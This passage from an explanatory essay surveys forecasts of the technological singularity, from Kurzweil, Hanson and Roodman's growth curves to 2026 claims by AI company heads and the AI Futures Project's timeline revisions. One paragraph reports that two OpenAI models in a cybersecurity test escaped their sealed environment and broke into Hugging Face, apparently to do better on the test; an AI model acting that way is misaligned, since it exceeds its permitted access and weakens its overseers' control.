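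That curve is exponential, so it has no end date, and Kurzweil has to supply thresholds. His threshold for 2029 is human-level AI. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, reports that Kurzweil linked this in 1999 to machines capable of a trillion calculations a second. That can't be the whole argument, because supercomputers reached that speed in the 1990s and were nowhere near human intelligence.

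The threshold for 2045 is much higher. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second, and that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy as much. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, the machine intelligence added each year would be a billion times all the human intelligence of 2005.

Kurzweil expects people to begin merging with machines in the 2030s, when tiny robots would enter the brain through the capillaries and connect it to computers elsewhere. He told The Guardian that this would expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045, roughly the result of twenty annual doublings. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul" singularității*. In September 2026, itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia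 egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he was standing by his forecast.

If Kurzweil has underestimated the computation needed to match the brain by a factor of a thousand, ten more doublings would make up the difference, which delays his date by only about ten years. But the date depends mostly on two other assumptions, that raw computation will turn into intelligence and that intelligence will quickly change the rest of the world. If either is wrong, no number of doublings will make up for it, and the growth curve provides no evidence for either.

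### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson drew a different pattern from history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, used estimates of world output going back two million years. He found that a few periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before, fitted them better than a single hyperbola did. These are the periods in the version he preferred:

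| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Farming made economic growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 140 times faster again. If another jump of similar size comes, the world economy will double every one to two and a half weeks.

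Hanson dated the jump by assuming that industry would last for as many doublings as earlier modes had. One way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 or 2120, depending on which earlier mode he used as the guide. Another gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, and two of those years had already passed. He concluded that a change to a much faster mode was likely within a century if the pattern held. A separate model in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), based on the supply of investment capital, put the change about a century and a half away.

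Any pattern based on so few past transitions is weak. Hanson also tried his preferred model on data that stopped at 1900, and it put the arrival of the industrial mode in 2060 instead of 2020. He accepted that the method was worse at estimating timing than growth rates.

Two decades after Hanson wrote his preferred model, it was also overestimating growth. In the model, the farming and industrial modes contribute equally in 2020, so growth should have been about midway between their rates, or 5.5% a year. The world economy was growing at about 3%, though this doesn't rule out another jump.

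### Roodman's 2047

David Roodman returned to the single accelerating curve but modelled it with the mathematics that financial economists use for share prices, in which each random shock affects everything that follows. Earlier curve-fitters had treated wars, plagues and inventions as errors around a smooth line, but a plague slows growth for a long time because it leaves fewer people to have ideas.

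He fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BC, when he puts it at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. He then ran it forward from 2019 thousands of times. Output became infinite in nearly every run, with a median year of 2047 and a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

The model is more conventional than that result suggests. Economists usually treat output as depending on labour, capital, skills and technology. Roodman's example starts with one unit of each and an output of 1. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the workers, factories and skills would double output, but the technology is also twice as good, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation triples everything, and output rises ninefold to 36. Standard models avoid this runaway growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless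 of research spending, whereas in Roodman's model more spending speeds up the improvement.

He doesn't think output will become infinite, because new inventions take time to spread and resources run out. When he added natural resources to a simpler version of the model, explosive growth used them up and output collapsed. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or crash.

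The range of 2031 to 2063 is also much too narrow for a forecast. It allows for random events and imprecise estimates of the model's parameters, but assumes that the equation is right. Roodman's checks cast some doubt on that. Growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and since 1990 it has been slower and steadier. The same model, started in 10,000 BC, gives a median explosion date of 1527.

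### Is the acceleration real?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) disputes that growth had been speeding up steadily for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, though hardly anyone doubts that it sped up around that time. He found most of the ancient data extremely unreliable. For example, the population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC in an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thinks a single step up around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration, and if he is right, forecasters have no historical trend to extend.

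In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed about the ancient data. A 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to change the apparent trend over the next fifteen centuries. But he argued that growth had clearly accelerated since 1500, where the figures are better, and that continuous acceleration explains this more simply than a series of separate jumps.

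Roodman replied in the same discussion that Garfinkel had tested too strong a claim. Garfinkel mainly asked whether the growth rate rises in full proportion to output, as in the *kN*² equation. Roodman estimates that it rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by a bit under half. Output would still reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that all of them may be over.

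The best evidence on that last point is the recent record. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting from AD 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the ones that followed took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. But the 15-year doubling ended in 1975, the next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still.

People who accept the acceleration disagree about its end date. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola for world output reached infinity in 2004, but he rejected it because even that one fitted badly. In *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust von Foerster's formula, a date around 2100 also fits the population figures reasonably well if the exponent is changed to 1.17. A hyperbola is nearly flat for most of its length, so small changes to the early data or the exponent can move the end date by decades.

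### Whether cheaper computing means more growth

The Australian economist John Quiggin raises a different objection to Kurzweil. In October 2026 he republished his 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near* in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), because he thought it already contained the analysis that the current debate about AI and growth needed. He accepts that computing will keep getting cheaper, but argues that the effect on the economy depends on how much more of it people will want, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand.

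If the elasticity is 1, a 1% fall in price raises the amount bought by about 1%, and total spending stays the same. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls about a thousandfold in twenty. With an elasticity of 1.2, people would then buy about 4,000 times as much computing, and spending on it would quadruple. With an elasticity of 0.8, they would buy about 250 times as much, and spending would fall by three quarters.

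These small differences in elasticity lead to completely different economies. Quiggin (2012) argues in *Singularity review repost* that when the elasticity is above 1, computing takes over one industry after another, and each begins to improve as fast as computer chips. Something like this happened to communications around 1990, when annual technical progress jumped from 4% or 5% to about 70%. When the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free and stops mattering much to growth, while haircuts and restaurant meals take as long as ever. Growth continues at around 3% only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

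He suggests one reason it might stay there. In weather forecasting, each further day of useful forecast takes many times more computing than the last, so exponentially cheaper computing brings only steady improvement. If many problems are like this, the economy could use huge amounts of computation without growing much faster.

Kurzweil replies that technology will get round the slow industries. Nobody needs faster cars if minds can travel as data, or faster freight if machines can assemble goods from atoms on the spot. Quiggin wasn't persuaded, because nanotechnology of that kind had produced almost nothing. Quiggin's argument still allows a singularity, but makes it depend on a number that nobody can measure in advance, and AI able to do most jobs would probably raise that number. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) wrote in late November that AI transforming a few fields,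 such as coding and mathematics, while leaving others largely alone was looking "a bit more plausible" than AI taking over the economy, though he added that no one could tell for sure.

Other economists reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree that AI's abilities are exploding, but think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that mass automation would shift output from consumption to investment, shrinking the consumer market for AI companies, which could deprive them of the profits that fund further innovation.

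### Early signs in the economy

William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, proposed looking for early signs of a singularity. According to *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (2018), he reasoned that it would have to begin with machines replacing labour ever faster, so output per worker should rise first. He found no such rise in 2015.

Eleven years later, Todd compared forecasts with events in 2026 and noted that AI had still had no large effect on employment or economic output, even though its abilities had grown faster than almost everyone predicted.

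One possible reply is that economic statistics measure the wrong thing. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that when technology could develop in very different ways, the path with faster GDP growth is often not the more prosperous one. Rapid technical progress could therefore have only a small effect on GDP. This may help someone who expects an intelligence explosion inside AI companies, but it is little use to anyone who derived a date from GDP.

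For Roodman's curve to reach infinity in 2047, world output would have to be growing by about 9% a year by now, and even a smooth path to 2063 would need about 5%. At the actual rate of roughly 3%, the same equation gives a date about sixty years away, in the late 2080s. If growth stays at 3%, the date will still be sixty years away in 2050.

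## The view that it has begun or is a few years away

The heads of AI companies judge the date more by what they see in their own laboratories, where AI already helps build its successors, than by economic statistics. During 2026, several of them announced that the singularity had started or was close. Some independent forecasters now expect an AI that can replace human AI researchers as soon as 2027.

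### Musk, Altman and Hassabis

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, told the Moonshots podcast in early January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reported that he meant the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, and that he compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole. He was more cautious in Davos later that month. According to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026), he thought AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of the year, and "no later than next year". He was therefore saying that the singularity had begun before the AI that is supposed to cause it existed. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, reported that in February he called a new social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity. On 22 July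 he wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity."

Musk has a poor record of predicting when AGI will arrive. Electrek (2026) points out that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't come.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the claim that got the most attention. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the Relentless podcast on 25 July. He had explained what he meant a year earlier in an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. He described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, and said it wasn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code without human help (Shivam, *AI singularity explained*). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that Altman's transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. His singularity is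 therefore much milder than Vinge's, and every new AI capability counts as another sign of it.

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told Albergotti that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in" (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, 2026). According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he expected AGI around 2030, or possibly 2029, and admitted that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms so that governments and economists would start preparing. So far he saw "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he said at Stanford in June that people would realise ten years later that they had been standing in the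 foothills. These statements are compatible with the singularity itself being years away.

All three men have products to sell, but there is a serious argument for what they say. If AI takes over AI research a bit at a time, self-improvement will not begin on a single day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the situation to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may not notice crossing the boundary. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described parts of the loop taking shape, with models automating some research and producing original discoveries. Some well-placed people had also staked their careers on self-improving AI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to found Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs. In October, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was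 "starting to get onto that RSI ...", referring to recursive self-improvement (quoted in The Random Archivist's *2027*).

### Do the claims fit any definition?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within days of Altman's remark with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that none of the company heads has defined the term, and then tries several definitions himself.

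He argues first that the age of abundance Musk promises hasn't arrived, and that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have been quietly hiring again. The world economy is still growing at its usual rate, which supports his argument. People also haven't merged with computers, which Kurzweil expects them to do.

Marcus assesses Good's version, in which machines far surpass people at everything intellectual, using ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, current AI can do at most two of them. He made that count before the autumn's results in mathematics, but meeting Good's standard would take much more than mathematics. Marcus thinks superintelligence will probably not come this decade, and considers Hassabis's "foothills" the safer claim.

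Control is the hardest issue for his argument. In July two OpenAI models, taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, escaped their sealed environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. James Barrat, who writes about the dangers of AI, took this as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". Of the people Shivam quotes, only Barrat agreed with Altman. Marcus answers that a person at OpenAI launched the test and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, adds that OpenAI could still shut the models down and that they were pursuing a task people had set. However, the attack ran to about 17,600 separate actions over several days, which casts doubt on how easily people can stop such a system. The incident was a real failure of control, but the models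 did not improve themselves.

In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney take two requirements from Vinge: the system must repeatedly improve itself, and its intelligence must exceed ours. They say current AI meets neither. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack because its weights were fixed, and people have to start any training run that would produce a smarter one. They reject the comparison with human intelligence because AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do.

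The point about fixed weights is correct, but Good's machine doesn't have to change itself. It only has to design a better successor, and a model with fixed weights could do that by writing the code and choosing the data for the next training run. The comparison with human intelligence is also less important than it seems, because an AI could fail at tasks a child can do and still be an excellent AI researcher. The better objection is that people still do essential work in AI development. Axios reported in August that they choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure.

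The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Business Insider that he doubted Altman really believed the threshold had been met, because Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

The remaining sense of "the singularity" is a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and Marcus doesn't think we have reached it. The best evidence that we have is that forecasters misjudged progress in mathematics by decades, but they were right about employment and growth. The term describes the present only in Altman's sense of a gradual process that has started, and a start in that sense is little guide to when anything dramatic will happen.

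### Dates from the laboratories

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". He forecasts a "country of geniuses in a data centre", meaning many AI systems as capable as the best human experts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei in February 2026 put the chance of this within ten years at 90% and expected it within a few years, possibly even that year. His remaining doubt was mostly about work whose results are hard to check. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic wasn't investing as if it fully believed this, but he understood why, since a company whose revenue grows tenfold a year can ruin itself by building for demand that arrives a little late.

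Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March that he believed AGI had effectively been achieved. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was helping the company train and release models faster, and that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed this up over the next twelve months.

Some of the shortest timelines now come from people who are frightened by them. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months, such as a disaster that kills a very large number of people or the overthrow of a government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Neither was giving a median estimate, and most people who worry about such things still expect the worst risks to be a few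 years away.

### The trends behind the forecasts

Most of these forecasts extend one of a few curves. The best known is METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete. METR times skilled people on each task, then works out how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time on the stricter version. At 50% success, Shivam gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and roughly twelve hours for the best models in early 2026, which is seven and a half doublings in about two years.

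The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, and a model with a twelve-hour horizon may finish a twelve-hour task in minutes. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, so the horizon would have to double 7.4 more times for a model to handle a year-long project. At four months per doubling, that would take two and a half years, until the middle of 2028.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. This lets Epoch compare models tested on different benchmarks, and it keeps the scale useful after the best models have reached top scores on older benchmarks. By Epoch's figures, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. At the usual rate, a gain of that size would take about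 four months.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to what METR's own data suggest. But no score on the index stands for AGI or superintelligence, so using it to predict a date for either requires converting points into another measure. That conversion may not hold for models far more capable than those it was based on.

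The cost of AI is also falling. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. This is the price of repeating what AI has already done, so it can't by itself show that AI will soon do something new. But if AI could do research, a company could at that rate run about thirteen times as many automated researchers a year later for the same money.

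Faster model releases are a weaker sign, because a company can call any improvement a new version. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to release its next frontier model and 73 to release the one after. In 2026, the average gap was about 60 days.

### AI 2027 and the model behind it

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has done the most to forecast dates from these trends. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates coding during 2027 and reaches superintelligence later that year. The group released a new model with later dates at the end of December 2025. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the new model put superintelligence in 2034, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own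 prediction was now "around 2030".

The first milestone in the model is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which is to human researchers what the automated coder is to programmers. Next comes AI at least as good as the top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

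The original version estimated when an automated coder would arrive by calculating when models on METR's curve would reach the horizon such a coder was thought to need. Choosing that horizon involves a lot of judgement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one because a new Claude model impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Combined with faster recent progress, it moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His co-author Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

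In August the group added a method it likes better. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from how much AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is the speed-up, so that *u* = 2 means twice as fast, the simple version assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

*u* − 1 = (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *u*₀ is the speed-up today, *t* is the number of months from now and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The part of the speed-up above 1 must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

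An error in the starting speed-up has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. A METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought those figures too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 delays the date by a year, to 2029. Doubling *d* to ten months moves it to early 2030. The main evidence for *d* comes from surveys in which Anthropic staff put their speed-up at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Taken at face value, those answers imply a doubling time of two months. The forecast uses a longer doubling time, partly because one of the models was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo chose a longer one still out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

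The full model adds feedback. It tracks "effective compute", the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. As AI does more of the research, software efficiency rises faster, which produces better AI. Computing power limits the pace, because researchers need it to run experiments and train new models. Once AI has automated coding, progress depends increasingly on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

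| Published | What the AI Futures Project expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario with automated coding and superintelligence in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland), superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
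| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

### The November revision

The last change came after METR reported on 5 November that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This surprised them because, three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

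All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Most of the results from the several methods they tried fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027.

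That agreement counts for less because the methods share much of their evidence. Several use figures from Anthropic or its employees' estimates, and METR's report was the biggest influence on the forecast. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to produce it, but Mother Jones notes that the company redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the central result. METR wouldn't be surprised by any acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

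The February date needs particular caution. It comes from discarding the runs that didn't match METR's estimate, which were nearly all of them. The remaining runs have unusual settings. The paper discusses several possible explanations for the model's failure but reaches no strong conclusion about whether those settings are right or the model is wrong in some other way. Even if the date is right, a single speed-up of 1.7 would not be an intelligence explosion.

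Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the revisions but worries that some people are overreacting. He also wonders why they needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

### Benchmarks and real work

Naam objects to the curves themselves. On the benchmark trend, the best models should manage very long tasks by now, and Todd used Anthropic's version of the capabilities index to estimate a length of 30 to 40 hours. But OpenAI and Google have published figures on how AI performs in their own research work, and there it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure is that low even after Naam adjusts it upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

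Part of the difference comes from the tests. METR needs tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, while real work is often vague and depends on things nobody wrote down. METR also times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam finds larger gaps than that, with estimates from the capabilities index 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, both at 80% success, and the original *AI 2027* forecast more than 100 times too long.

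The 80% standard makes the contrast look larger. If many short tasks fail because of bad instructions, the 80% horizon will be short no matter how capable the model is. In the same OpenAI data, agents completed nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

A 100-fold gap is also only about seven doublings, which at four months each would push the forecast dates back by a little over two years. That estimate holds only if performance on real work doubles as fast as performance on benchmarks. Naam argues that it doesn't, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company is too little to confirm this, but if the slower growth continues, a date in 2027 or 2028 will be much too early.

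### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has interviewed most of the leading figures in AI, used to be one of the better-informed sceptics. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In February he repeatedly asked Amodei why AI companies weren't building systems that learn on the job as people do. Zvi described him as "obsessed" with the subject.

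On 13 November, Dwarkesh Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He wrote that "we're only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months ..." from AI as good as the best humans at AI research. Buntz quotes the passage in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. Patel also expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. His view had begun to change before the essay and before METR's report. In mid-October, he already thought AI was "a couple years away" from matching people across all cognitive domains, according to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026).

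A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. In *Grant Sanderson*, an earlier conversation Patel published with the mathematics educator of that name, he said that progress in mathematics would show what to expect in other fields as AI improved. If AI could go from contest problems to famous open questions in so short a time, AI research might be next, and it is the one field where success would speed up all the others.

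Patel has read too much into AI's progress in mathematics before. In the same conversation, he recalled asking Sanderson three years earlier whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson correctly predicted that it would turn out to be one more benchmark. AI research is also harder to check than a proof, because testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks of expensive computing. Released models still don't learn on the job, so Patel's new date seems to depend on AI either doing first-rate research without that ability or gaining it soon.

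Patel has also been listening to people with information he can't examine. In October he described a conversation with somebody at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months, or by July 2027. When Patel asked whether the reason was a new model or some evaluation, the person said he couldn't talk about it.

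## The view that decades and several breakthroughs remain

Many researchers still believe, as Patel once did, that AI won't take over most work until it learns more like a person. They accept that current models are improving quickly, but think AGI needs scientific advances that nobody has made yet. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also expects a long wait, but because he thinks automating a whole economy takes a great deal of time and hardware even if no new ideas are needed.

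### What is said to be missing

Most of the criticism concerns large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots and agents, and scaling, which means improving them with more data and computing power. Yann LeCun said before he left Meta as chief AI scientist in 2025 that bigger LLMs would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). He wants a "world model", a system that learns how the world works from video and other sensory data, and predicts the gist of what happens next instead of every word or pixel. A robot running an early version followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is trying to extend this to general planning.

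Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Sam Altman has predicted that somebody will find a new architecture that is as big an improvement as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. Marcus, in *BREAKING* (2026), takes this as an admission that scaling has failed, because fourteen months earlier Altman had said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus goes too far, since Altman didn't say that AGI was impossible without a better architecture.

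The most explicit list of unsolved problems comes from a forum writer, Yarrow Bouchard, whose *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) names six: hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into tasks that contain smaller tasks), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard thinks LLMs have made no progress on any of them. That seems too strong, at least for planning, where Transformer reports that the best models are improving but often remain unreliable on long jobs.

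| Who | What they think is missing | Date estimate, with the year they gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A world model learned largely by observation and used for planning | At least a decade (2024) |
| Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning | Continual learning from the system's own experience | Even odds by about 2040 (2010s) |
| François Chollet, creator of the ARC puzzle tests | Working out new solutions on the spot from familiar pieces | About 2030 (2025) |
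| Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned brain researcher | Learning through movement, with map-like models of objects, as he thinks the brain does | No specific year |
| Ilya Sutskever | Generalising as reliably as people do | 5 to 20 years (2025) |
| Demis Hassabis | Continual learning, better memory and long-term planning | About 2030 (2026) |
| Gary Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules, combined with neural networks | Superintelligence probably not this decade (2026) |
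| Stuart Russell | Building up concepts over time, and planning at many levels | About 80 years (2019) |
| Yarrow Bouchard | The six problems above | Very unlikely within 5 to 10 years, no date beyond that (2025) |

The estimates in the table don't all refer to the same event. Sutskever's is for a system that can learn as well as a person and then become superhuman. People who think a breakthrough is missing don't necessarily expect a wait of decades. Chollet and Hassabis both think something important is missing, but they still expect AGI in about 2030.

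Russell's estimate is the longest, and it dates from 2019. *Human Compatible*, his book from that year, also listed language understanding among the missing advances. Bigger models have since provided most of that ability, without anyone solving it as a separate problem. Other advances listed as missing in the table may arrive the same way.

### Agreement about the gaps, disagreement about the cure

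The lists overlap considerably. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, reports that people most often name lasting memory, causal reasoning and continual learning as what scaling alone leaves out. *Continual Learning* (2025) uses a scorecard that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues based on research into human cognition. On that scorecard, AI had made effectively no progress in storing long-term memories. LeCun, Chollet, Sutskever and Bouchard make much the same point as one another, that a person needs far less experience than a machine to cope with something new.

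Sutton and Marcus disagree about what to build. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods which exploit more computing power usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. Anyone who accepts that will see Marcus's symbols and rules as a return to an approach that has already proved less effective. Marcus thinks pure learning has been tried enough and still makes basic errors.

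LeCun wants a system to learn much of how the world works by watching, and then to use that knowledge when it acts. Sutton thinks an agent should instead learn mainly by pursuing goals and seeing what happens. The chapter on robots in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is closer to Sutton's view, because it argues that passively watching video can't teach an agent how to act. LeCun would also replace the basic design of language models, whereas Hassabis wants to add the missing abilities to systems that contain them.

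These plans can't all be the quickest route to AGI, and some of the money behind them will be wasted. But only one has to work, and different companies are trying them at the same time. The disagreement is therefore a reason to give a wide range of dates, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away.

### What the AAAI survey asked

People who doubt scaling often cite a survey from the same AAAI (2025) report, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey covered 475 people, about a fifth of them students. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research laboratory. Slightly more than half were in North America.

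TechSpot reported the result as 76% of all 475 respondents, which is probably wrong. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and AAAI says just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots. If the share for the AGI questions was somewhere in between, only about 150 to 260 people answered them, all of whom had chosen the subject.

The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. It might include reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, or it might mean only bigger text predictors. The distinction matters because AAAI published the report in March 2025, soon after the first models trained to reason step by step appeared, and that training has produced much of the progress since. In the same survey, 62% of respondents thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level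 reasoning. Fewer would probably say so now that language models are solving open problems in mathematics.

The survey question was also not about timing, so someone who expected the missing idea the following year would have answered the same way as someone who expected it in 2090. Commenting on the survey, Russell told New Scientist that the huge investment in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him. This is a criticism of how companies spend their money and gives little indication of when they will succeed.

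### How soon a new paradigm could arrive

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander grants the sceptics, for the sake of argument, that LLMs will never become AGI and that the field needs a new paradigm, meaning a change of basic method. He then asks how long that change would take.

He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. One way to write it is that if a paradigm is *a* years old, the chance that it survives at least another *x* years is

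*a* / (*a* + *x*)

The transformer dates from 2017, so *a* is nine. The formula gives even odds of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance of one within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the formula gives even odds of an advance that big within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. People who think LLMs are enough often expect AGI in three to five years as well, so he concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to stop worrying about the near future.

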